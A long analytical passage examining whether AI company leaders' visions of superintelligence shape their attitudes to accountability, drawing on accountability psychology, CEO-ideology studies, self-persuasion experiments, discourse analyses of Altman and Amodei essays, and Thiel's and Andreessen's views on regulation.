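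Under other conditions, expecting to be held accountable can make judgement worse. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked participants for their thoughts on controversial political questions, and had some state their position first. Participants who expected to face someone of unknown views, and had not yet taken a position, gave more complex and self-critical answers, while those who had taken one became more rigid and defensive. Tetlock later told Julie Beck of The Atlantic that being accountable "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good".

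A congressional hearing meets few of these conditions. By the time an AI chief executive appears, he has usually published his views, and his staff have told him what each senator thinks. These experiments suggest that he will flatter the senators somewhat and defend himself a good deal, but not rethink much. An outside tester who examines a model before the company decides whether to release it has a better chance of changing the company's mind, if the company takes the tester seriously.

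That proviso matters because two of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, legitimacy and expertise, are also parts of felt accountability as Schillemans and his colleagues define it. A leader who thinks no outsider understands superintelligence may answer every question politely and learn nothing from the questions. If he thinks this because of his vision of the future, that vision has weakened one of the main benefits of accountability, even if he never refuses to appear before anyone.

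People also answer to more than one audience. In the experiment *Do the Right Thing*, professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Making them accountable could lead them to stress whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. The head of an AI company might answer to investors, or to researchers who could leave for a rival, so he may feel highly accountable and still give the public little weight.

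Overman and Schillemans (2022), in *Toward a Public Administration Theory of Felt Accountability*, build on psychology experiments to argue that formal accountability works only when individuals believe that somebody will hold them to account in future. The closest anyone has come to testing this theory on people like AI leaders is a survey by Schillemans and colleagues, answered by 498 heads of public agencies in seven countries (45% of those approached). Unlike the students in most laboratory experiments, these people run organisations. But they work within the state, and people who found ministry oversight intolerable would probably not have taken the job.

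### Executives' politics and their companies' conduct

A belief might influence a person's survey answers but have no effect on how a company with a board, investors and competitors behaves. The position explanation implies that this is true of AI companies. Research on chief executives' politics partly tests this by comparing how companies in similar situations behave under leaders with different values.

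M. K. Chin, Donald Hambrick and Linda Treviño studied 249 American chief executives in *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013). They judged each executive's politics from donations made to the two main parties in the years before taking the job, and compared this with ratings of the company's social responsibility. Companies led by liberals made greater advances in social responsibility than those led by conservatives, and the difference was larger when the chief executive had more power relative to other top managers. A passage from the paper in Social Science Space (2013) calls the conservatives "fair weather supporters", who cut social programmes when profits fell, while the liberals tended to keep them.

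The donations came before the appointment, so becoming chief executive cannot have caused their politics, but a board that already wanted a more responsible company might have chosen a liberal to run it. A later study of 751 chief executives, *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019), also found that companies with more liberal leaders behaved more responsibly and committed fewer irresponsible acts. Other research has found no such effect. Employees' politics may matter too. In *Red, blue, and purple firms*, Hambrick and two other colleagues found that political donations by a company's staff predicted its advances in social responsibility.

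These studies count against the strongest version of the position explanation, in which it makes no difference who is in charge. If the effect grows with the leader's power, it should be larger at an AI company whose founder controls the votes. But the finding about employees complicates this, because a safety-minded company's conduct might depend as much on the people it hires as on its chief executive.

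They provide much less evidence about accountability. In Bovens's terms, social responsibility is a virtue, and a generous company with a clean environmental record may still fight regulators who want to inspect it. Being a Democrat is also very different from expecting superintelligence. And a tendency found across hundreds of established companies may not hold among the leading AI developers, a group so small that one unusual founder could reverse it.

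### Arguing for a belief until one holds it

If leaders do act on their beliefs, it matters where the beliefs came from. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since someone who believes a falsehood shows no sign of lying. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested this idea in two experiments with 688 people in all. The basic procedure had five steps:

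1. Participants take an intelligence test but do not learn how well they did.
2. The experimenters tell half of them that they will be able to earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they did well. The control group hears nothing about this.
3. Everyone states in private how likely they think it is that they scored among the top two in a randomly chosen group.
4. The experimenters give participants imprecise feedback on their results, so that some become more confident than others purely by luck.
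5. Those who received the offer try to impress people playing the part of employers, who judge how well they did.

The third step has to draw out what people really believe, so the experimenters set it up to make exaggerating lower a participant's chance of winning a prize. Each participant names the probability P at which they would be equally happy with a lottery that pays the prize with probability P and a bet that pays the same prize if they are in the top two. The experimenters then draw a probability at random. If it is higher than P, the participant plays the lottery at the odds drawn, and if it is lower, they win only if they are in the top two.

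Suppose a woman thinks her chance of being in the top two is 50% but claims 70%. If the experimenters draw 60%, she gives up a 60% chance of the prize for one she believes is 50%. Understating her chance can cost her money in the same way, so she does best to report what she believes.

People who knew they would have to impress someone were more confident, even though the people they wanted to impress would not see their answers. Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception*, an early draft, reports that they were 50% more overconfident than the control group. This is a relative increase, so if the control group overrated their chances by ten percentage points, for example, the others would have overrated theirs by fifteen.

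In *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, their account for general readers, the experimenters report that the self-deception was also useful, because higher confidence made people more persuasive. They could separate the effect of confidence from that of ability because luck in the fourth step had made some people more confident than others who had done equally well.

Beliefs about one's own intelligence, which the laboratory study tested, are quite different from a theory of history. A later study, *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), took place at international debating competitions, where the organisers give each team a topical motion and randomly assign the side it must argue. Random assignment matters because people usually argue for what they already believe. If we found that lobbyists for nuclear power thought it safe, we could not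 tell whether the job had created the belief or attracted people who held it. In these debates, any average difference in belief between the two sides comes from having to argue the assigned position.

The researchers asked debaters about facts relevant to the motion and about their confidence in their side, and rewarded accurate answers. Before the debate began, debaters' beliefs had already moved towards the side they had to argue. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but neither an hour of opposing arguments nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed them.

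AI leaders have far more reason to persuade themselves than debaters do. They make the same case for years to investors, recruits and governments, and they may become very rich if it succeeds. Nobody can yet check whether superintelligence will be safer under one company's control than another's, whereas a debater's factual errors can be corrected quickly. However, unlike the debaters, AI leaders chose their side, often because of what they already believed. The effect in debaters was small and concerned particular facts, and the experiments did not test whether self-persuasion could create a whole worldview.

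The experiments therefore suggest that self-persuasion explains a founder's confidence in his company better than it explains a fear he had before he founded it. Self-persuasion could just as easily convince him that a particular bill would do more harm than good.

A leader may sincerely hold a belief because it serves their interests. Private messages that match the leader's speeches are therefore evidence against the strategy explanation, but not against self-persuasion. Turning down a valuable contract because of the belief is evidence against both, since a belief that grew out of an interest seldom leads someone to act against that interest. This evidence is weaker if the refusal also brings admiration or helps with recruitment.

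### What AI researchers think

If everyone who understands AI shared its leaders' visions, there would be less need to explain those visions by interest or self-persuasion. In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their hopes, their values and the role the public should play, and published the results as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Existential risk was not the researchers' main worry, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by team member Karanam. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% were concerned about misinformation, 65% about the use of personal data without consent and 59% about cybercrime. More than half thought AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9% thought the reverse.

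So when the chief executives talked about extinction, they were not simply repeating what most of their field was saying. Samuel Marks's claim that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed could still be true, since most AI researchers do not work on the most advanced models. The field also changes quickly, and researchers may have become more worried since summer 2024.

An older survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 524 machine-learning researchers whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. They most trusted scientific and international organisations, and only moderately trusted most Western technology companies. A strong majority also wanted their own institutions to review research for possible harms before publication, but people can support review by their own profession and still think the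 public has little to contribute.

In the London survey, 51% of the researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. This fits the suggestion by Nguyen and colleagues that practitioners may take inevitability for granted, although someone can think AGI is inevitable and still want strict rules for the companies that build it. A direct test of the conviction explanation would be whether researchers who think AGI is inevitable want the public to have less say than those who do not.

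## What studies of leaders' essays have found

Chief executives seldom answer surveys, but several have written long essays about the future of AI. Scholars have studied these essays using discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text takes for granted as well as what it argues. For example, "AI will transform work" and "companies will replace workers with AI" could describe the same layoffs, but only the second names anyone a worker could ask for an explanation.

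The linguist Norman Fairclough divides the analysis of a text into three stages. The analyst describes the vocabulary and grammar, then interprets how the writer produced the text and how readers might understand it, and finally explains why such a text appeared in its society. Anyone can check the description against the text. The explanation is the stage that could support the claim that a leader's position determines what he writes, but it involves much more guesswork. Critics complain that analysts pick passages to suit their own politics and assume how a text affects readers without asking them.

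### Two essays and four shared moves

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett compares two essays from autumn 2024. Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age", published on September 23, is about a thousand words long. It drew attention for its forecast that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October and is at least ten times as long. Amodei imagines the five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. If everything goes right, he writes, medicine will defeat most diseases, billions of people will escape poverty and liberal democracy will revive.

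Barkett calls both essays sociotechnical imaginaries, a term that Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use for shared public visions of a good future that science and technology will bring. They developed it mainly by studying governments, such as South Korea's when it promoted nuclear power. Barkett's worry is that a democratic government must answer to its citizens for such a vision, whereas a company need not. The paper finds four rhetorical moves in both essays:

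| Move | Altman's essay | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaiming prophecy while practising it | Admits the story will not be entirely positive, then calls the upside "so tremendous" | Dislikes leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts a doubled human lifespan |
| Presenting AGI as inevitable | Makes the Intelligence Age the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | Says AI speeds up the journey to "where humanity was already headed" |
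| Absorbing concessions to risk | Raises the loss of jobs, then has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" | Lists five limits on what intelligence can speed up, then forecasts 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 |
| Implying that the firm is indispensable | Uses "we" for all of humanity and for the people building AI | Keeps Anthropic mostly offstage while describing a future that needs a company like it |

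Some of these examples are weaker than others. Altman's supposed disclaimer concedes that there are risks but does not mention prophets or hype, so the most striking of the four moves appears in only one essay. Barkett also emphasizes Altman's three-word history of the field, "deep learning worked", which sounds like a law of nature. But *The Intelligence Age*, Lockwood's page of notes on the essay, quotes a longer version that adds "we dedicated increasing resources to it", which was a decision people made.

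Amodei fits better, though not as well as Barkett suggests. Barkett reads Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union fell, as a forecast that democracy will win for good. But Amodei calls this outcome optimistic, writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and says he sees no strong reason to think AI favours it. Barkett sensibly proposes that a caveat is honest rather than rhetorical if it narrows the claims that follow or leaves room for real alternatives. By that test, Amodei's caveats about democracy are honest.

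Barkett missed the best example of a concession to risk. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports that Altman also warned of wars over AI, and of AI becoming a tool for the rich, if computing power stays scarce. He proposed cheaper and more plentiful computing power as the remedy, so he treated a danger of AI as a reason to build more of it. OpenAI also needs that computing power for its own business.

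Calling AI inevitable is also in tension with implying that one's company is indispensable. If AI is coming anyway, no single company is needed to bring it about. A company can be indispensable only to making it go well, which is the argument from the careful builder. Amodei comes close to making this argument when he explains that he usually talks about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits regardless, while people's actions can greatly change the risks. Barkett treats indispensability as something the essays convey without openly arguing for it, but Amodei does argue openly for much of it, so readers can dispute it.

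### Whether the likeness comes from their position

Barkett infers from these shared moves that the vision reflects "position rather than personality". Altman and Amodei have good reason to sound different, since they compete with each other and run companies with different cultures. Barkett argues that if their essays still work in the same way, their shared position is probably part of the cause. Barkett grants that imitation, coordination and market pressure may also be causes.

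Imitation is a stronger alternative explanation for the similarities than the paper suggests. Altman published first, and he and Amodei had already worked together. According to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI before he left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. People who have spent years discussing the same prospect in one small organisation may keep describing it in similar ways wherever they work next.

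Both companies also needed enormous sums from investors. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered whether Altman's essay was timed to help OpenAI close a funding round of more than $6 billion. Investors' tastes could explain the similarity, but would not show whether it came from position or strategy, because any company that needs money is under pressure to appeal to investors, and a shrewd leader will choose to do so. The timing does not help much either, because AI companies raise money so often that an essay published in almost any month could look like part of a funding effort.

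In reply to the strategy explanation, Barkett argues that such essays serve a company's existing interests but also give it new ones, because they create the role of steward of humanity's technological future and the company then takes on that role's interests. This may be true, but nothing in the two texts favours it over the simpler strategy explanation.

Two essays are also a very small sample. If half of all visionary essays about technology contained these four moves, two picked at random would both contain them a quarter of the time, whatever their writers' positions. Barkett also has no text for comparison from a firm in a different position, such as a Chinese laboratory or a company well behind the leaders. Barkett limits the claim to firms that combine advanced technology, a strong emphasis on safety, an interest in policy and claims about the fate of civilisation, and notes that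 no other firm fits. But those claims about civilisation are a large part of what the theory is supposed to explain, so a leading company whose chief executive never made them would fall outside the theory instead of counting against it.

*The Stories We Govern By* supplies some of the missing comparison. In it, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev examine three manifestos to compare what future each writer wants, which groups and values they favour, what they think technology is for, and how much power they think people have to change course. The manifestos come from Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which criticises the industry and wants technology to serve marginalised communities. None of the three writers runs a leading AI developer. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless people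 adopt the writer's own remedy. They also cite a 2022 study that found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany described AI as inevitable.

So people outside AI companies also talk of inevitability, although Oldenburg and Papyshev use the idea loosely. Warning that something will happen unless people act is not determinism, because it assumes they can change the outcome, and the Distributed AI Research Institute insists that communities can refuse to build a technology. Andreessen's faith in free markets is closer to determinism.

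A study that they mention only in passing supports the position explanation rather better. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found that different kinds of stakeholder framed their concerns about AI in distinct ways. We should expect this if an organisation's position shapes what it writes. But we should also most expect organisations to write strategically when they respond to a draft law.

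### Scoring fourteen texts

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to make this kind of reading more systematic. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. Pérez-Urbina began with 19 people who control how companies fund, develop and deploy AI, found 32 suitable texts, and kept two by each of the seven who had written the most. These were Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The study left out Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis because they had published no suitable texts.

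Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences as expressing or contradicting the doctrine, gave the more central ideas double weight, and adjusted for length. Two scores follow:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = (the smaller of pro and anti) / (pro + anti)

In the paper's invented example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the engine of progress, weighted 2 each, and four that praise efficiency, weighted 1 each. Per thousand words, that makes 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If replies to critics add 2 more points and the points against the doctrine come to 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5. Balance is 5/(10 + 5), or 0.33, on a scale from 0 (completely one-sided) to 0.5 (evenly divided).

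The arithmetic is transparent, but the labels depend on judgement, and some are questionable. Refuting a criticism raises a writer's adherence score whether or not the refutation is correct. Proposing a technical fix counts double even if the problem is technical, so a security engineer who correctly explained how to patch a flaw would score as rather ideological.

With those reservations, the results count against Barkett's claim that the two essays share an identical structure. Altman's essay came out as one-sided and strongly in favour of the doctrine. Amodei's came out as what Pérez-Urbina calls benign techno-optimism, which combines utopian hopes with the view that institutions and human values must steer the technology. The two findings are compatible, because essays can contain the same moves in very different proportions. But the proportions matter for accountability, since a writer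 who thinks good outcomes depend on governance leaves a role for regulators.

The difference between them also suggests that position does not explain everything, though it does not show whether Amodei's caution is sincere or a matter of branding. Pérez-Urbina raises the second possibility, suggesting that benign optimism could protect the industry's control over its own oversight. However, if reckless and careful optimism both count as self-serving, probably any hopeful essay would.

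In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer mentions a risk and then manages, justifies or resolves it in a way that favours technology. The exception is Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which mentions no risks. This finding extends one of the moves Barkett identified to more writers, but it reveals little about a writer's attitude, because the pattern appears at both ends of the scale. The 13 texts include Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, which scored among the most critical of the doctrine.

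Five of the seven writers grew more favourable to the doctrine over time. In 2020 Pichai wrote an article on why Google thought AI needed regulation; by 2025 he was stressing that policy should address risks "without stymying innovation". Altman's score moved from moderate to extreme between July and September 2024. Few people change their whole picture of history in two months, so something other than conviction probably changed the score. It may have been only the audience, as Pérez-Urbina cautions. The July text was a newspaper article about who would control AI, and the September one was a post on Altman's own site. Two texts from each writer are too few to distinguish a change of mind from a change of subject.

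### Amodei's essay of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", which is a harder test of Barkett's pattern because its subject is danger. The essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings.

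Amodei does use the language of inevitability. Quartz quotes him calling what is coming a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In the extracts in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he also describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities and says that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successors. He is more cautious about dates than this tone suggests, and in another extract, in skybrian's *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, he allows that powerful AI "could also be considerably further out".

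Amodei again distances himself from people who treat AI as a religion, but this time he means those who prophesy doom. He also now brings Anthropic into the discussion. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* points out that his remedy for badly behaved AI is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's own method of training a model on a written document of values. This makes the company's importance explicit, whereas in Barkett's theory it is implied.

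The essay's treatment of risk fits Barkett's pattern least well. In that pattern, an optimistic story absorbs each danger as it arises, whereas this essay is organised around the dangers. Quartz takes its thesis to be that the prize is too valuable for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down. A reader could conclude either that outsiders must slow it down, which is a case for accountability, or that nobody can. The same man, heading the same company, wrote an essay with a noticeably different structure fifteen months later. If leaders' positions explain their essays, a change in his position could account for the difference, but Barkett's version of this explanation does not specify which changes would matter.

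### Vague dates and mixed doctrines

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, connects these visions to accountability more directly. The paper distinguishes ordinary hype, which collapses when results promised soon fail to appear, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. It sorts statements by AI leaders under nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself (what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it will make money), and five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists drive deep hype because they profit from grand and uncertain promises. Leaders can describe AGI as imminent when they want investment and as distant when someone asks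 for results, and so avoid answering for their forecasts in the short term.

This would be a serious charge if the evidence for it were better. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements, and contradictory dates from different people do not show that any one of them is being evasive. Altman's "few thousand days" is vague but still testable. If it means 2,000 to 5,000 days, he is predicting superintelligence between early 2030 and the middle of 2038. The paper also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, which looks weaker now than when it was written. By January 2026 Amodei could cite an estimate that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model completed tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. A stronger test would compare the dates that one leader gives to investors with those he gives to regulators in the same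 month.

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues largely take experts at their word and sort them by what they expect. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first can neutralise every rival's defences and rule unchallenged. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without overturning the basic order of states and markets. The researchers are not neutral, since they work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. Their scheme is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Believers in dominance and in extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but differ over whether anyone will learn to control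 superintelligence in time.

Many experts do not commit to a single doctrine, and Amodei's public statements fit more than one. Like Altman and Hassabis, he signed the 2023 statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and he has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10–25%. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* he wants a coalition of democracies to secure a clear lead in AI and use it to set the terms for everyone else, which is much closer to the dominance doctrine. The two doctrines imply opposite positions on regulation, so nobody could predict from Amodei's vision alone which laws he would support.

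That is a problem for the simplest version of the conviction explanation, in which a leader's vision determines his conduct. It also leaves self-persuasion possible. A leader who feared extinction would need to change his mind about only one technical question to have a reason to race, which is whether his company can learn to control superintelligence.

### What an essay leaves unknown

Amodei writes that he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely". He probably does, but someone writing strategically would say the same. He also thanks seven named reviewers and "many people at Anthropic" for reading drafts of the essay, so colleagues had a chance to influence what he published. Diaries, emails and testimony under oath are better evidence of private belief.

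Studying the essays also can't show how they affected readers. Barkett calls them attempts to establish a vision because the study has no evidence about whether anyone accepted it. An effect is plausible, given the experiment in which a short article about God's control of the Earth weakened support for climate policy. Testing for one would require a similar experiment in which some people read Altman or Amodei, others read something else, and all are then asked how much oversight AI companies need.

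It is even harder to show that leaders' visions influence their conduct, because the same commercial pressure may shape both a leader's essays and his lobbying. Pérez-Urbina recommends checking what leaders write against their companies' products, lobbying and treatment of workers. The essays offer little to check about public accountability. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei calls it dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world" and hopes for close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. But cooperating with governments is different from answering to them, and he says little about who should question a company like his or what should happen if its answers are poor.

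## Leaders and investors who tie regulation directly to their vision

Amodei leaves open who should question a company like his. A few other powerful people in technology have said explicitly what their visions of the future imply for regulators. Their statements are the best direct evidence for Bucar's claim, although hardly any of these people run AI companies.

### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

The most explicit is Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells surveillance software to governments. In September and October 2025 he gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, for a Christian group called the Acts 17 Collective. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a false saviour who gains power over the whole world shortly before it ends. The lectures were off the record, but several news outlets obtained recordings. Going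 by the account in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People fear that technology will destroy them, through nuclear war, for example, or runaway AI.
2. A ruler can win power by talking about Armageddon constantly and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters.
3. Safety everywhere requires control everywhere, and so a world government.
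4. A world government would have no rival and nobody could leave it, so it would become a tyranny and put an end to science.
5. People who call for global limits on technology are therefore helping the tyrant to power.

Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). He gave the climate activist Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples, and called them and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Bostrom is an odd choice because he has advised moving quickly towards superintelligence, though he argued in 2019 that some inventions might be too dangerous without much stronger global governance.

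Thiel treats the regulator as the catastrophe, whereas most arguments against regulating AI say it is too slow or too ignorant to be useful. In the terms that Schillemans and his colleagues use for felt accountability, he denies that the forum is legitimate. Making it more expert would not answer his objection, because he would see a better-informed world government as only a more effective tyrant. Robert Fuller, a historian of America's obsession with the Antichrist, says in The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* that once people label their adversaries in such cosmic terms, "there's going to be no compromise".

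The third step is the weak one. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, but such a treaty would not create a world state. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors visit chemical plants, and these countries still govern themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, makes the same point about the Paris climate agreement, which elected governments carry out and voters can reverse. Besides, most of the AI laws that companies fight are national or local.

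Thiel also expects much less of AI than most of the people whose companies he might be defending. His vision is mainly about stagnation, which he thinks will ruin society unless people take more risks. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that AI was roughly as big as the internet was in the late 1990s. If AI is only that powerful, leaving it unregulated is only modestly dangerous. Someone who expects superintelligence could share Thiel's fear of tyranny and still want strict oversight, because the company that controlled it might itself become tyrannical.

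In the third lecture, Thiel described "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as parts of an Antichrist-like system and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". In the longer extracts in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'*, he recalls working at PayPal on technology "to evade these policies of the world's powers and principalities". "Principalities and powers" is Paul's name for hostile spiritual rulers, so Thiel is describing a product built to escape the authorities in words that cast them as demonic. This is about as close as anyone comes to stating Bucar's connection in the first person, but it concerns payments technology from a quarter of a century ago, not AI.

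### What Thiel put into print

Thiel has since published two essays on the Antichrist with Sam Wolfe in First Things, a conservative religious journal. One of them, *Voyages to the End of the World* (November 2025), follows the figure through four works of fiction, beginning with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, about an island run by scientists. The part closest to the lectures discusses the comic *Watchmen*, whose villain fakes an alien invasion so that the United States and the Soviet Union will accept a single government. Thiel and Wolfe write that he knows "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future". That description would also fit Thiel's own lectures, which warn of a coming world dictator. Thiel and Wolfe reject both Antichrist and Armageddon and hope for a third way, which they do not describe.

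The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, July 2026), argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times. Thiel and Wolfe think Benedict suspected Hans Küng of being the Antichrist. Küng was a liberal theologian who sought world peace through an ethic that all religions could share.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presents this second essay as a portrait of a technocrat who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes". Thiel and Wolfe never mention regulation in it, and they mention AI once, in a list of things that frighten the young. They name no regulator or critic of AI in the first essay either. The case that Thiel is an enemy of regulators therefore rests on his spoken remarks. He may have left policy out of the essays because he thought it would not persuade religious readers, or because it did not belong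 in literary and theological writing. But he and Wolfe fault Benedict for hinting at the end of the world instead of speaking plainly, which makes their own reticence look strange.

### Whether Thiel means it

Thiel was interested in apocalyptic theology long before the AI boom, so he did not take up the Antichrist to defend his AI investments. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, a repost of a WIRED article, traces his interest in the apocalyptic theory of the German jurist Carl Schmitt back about thirty years. He opened his 2007 essay *The Straussian Moment* with Tennyson's lines about a "Federation of the world", and he discussed the Antichrist on the record with the Hoover Institution in *Part II* of an interview before he lectured on it. Lonsdale, a colleague and friend for almost 25 years, vouches for him as a thinker in *Taking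 Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. But Thiel's dislike of taxes and government is also old, so the long record can't show whether his theology produced his politics or the reverse.

The leaked recordings may not reveal what Thiel really believes, even though people tend to be franker off the record. He remarked in one lecture that keeping people out is "a pretty good marketing shtick if you want everybody to hear about something", as Clarke (2025) reports in *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*. He had also already made the main argument in public. D'Ancona, in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, quotes him telling Douthat that anyone who talks about existential risks should also consider the risk of a one-world state. The recordings contain no sign that he privately laughs at the idea. The closest is a remark quoted in Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist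 Is Interesting* (2025), that there were rational objections to a world state, such as very high tax rates, but that without the Bible "you will never find it scary enough". He could have said this out of sincere religious belief or because he was choosing his most frightening argument.

Thiel's views have lost him some goodwill. Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous" when he took the lectures to Rome in March 2026, according to Bove's *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (2026). *Tech billionaire Peter Thiel takes on popes, delves into end-times theology* (Baptist News Global, 2026) reports that he accused Pope Leo XIV that July of being a Chinese communist agent. In the San Francisco lectures, he had worried that Vice President JD Vance, whose Senate campaign he funded, was "too close to the Pope". A purely strategic man who needed conservative Catholics as allies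 would probably have kept quiet about the pope. Still, a billionaire can easily withstand ridicule, and there is no sign that he has lost a contract or an ally in government over his views.

Critics point out that the theology suits Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg calls the Antichrist a composite of everyone who would constrain Thiel's investments. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) connects the timing of the lectures to investors' anxieties about an AI bubble. But the theology fits poorly with one important interest, Palantir, which helps governments watch people. Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might find the company's technology useful. Thiel conceded in the lectures that companies like PayPal and Palantir get "partially co-opted". Someone designing a theology to protect Palantir would be unlikely to have associated surveillance with the Antichrist.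 But giving up Palantir's government work would be the obvious financial sacrifice for someone who believed this, and Thiel has not done it.

Thiel's break with Yudkowsky is hard to interpret because Thiel's investments and Yudkowsky's views both changed. *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*, a book excerpt in Gizmodo, reports that Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005. He had fewer AI investments to protect then, which favours the strategy explanation. But Yudkowsky hoped at that time to build a safe superintelligence himself. He now wants governments to stop everyone from building one, which is what Thiel says he fears.

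In January 2026, Lichtenberg reports, Thiel made one of his biggest political donations in years to help defeat a proposed tax on California's billionaires. A state tax is very far from world government, since Californians vote on it themselves and a billionaire can move to Texas. Thiel therefore has a strong financial reason to oppose the tax but no theological one. He probably does fear a world state, but his interests seem to determine which laws he treats as steps towards it, or at least which ones he pays to defeat.

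### Marc Andreessen and the cost of slowing down

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He mentioned deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, but did not estimate how many people a given rule would kill or how many it might protect. The ideas he listed as enemies include existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle (the rule that one should prove a new thing safe before using it).

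Andreessen does think that developers are accountable to their customers. In the same manifesto he accuses credentialed experts of being "unelected" and "unaccountable", and he praises the discipline of the market, in which a seller must improve or go out of business when buyers stay away. By Bovens's definition, a market imposes consequences but is a poor forum, because customers can punish a company by leaving without ever getting an explanation from it, and the people an AI system harms are often not its customers.

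His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns stakes in many AI companies. In December 2023 his partner Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would back or oppose politicians according to their attitude to technology. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The committee's backers, who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised more than $100 million. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored a state bill that mainly required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

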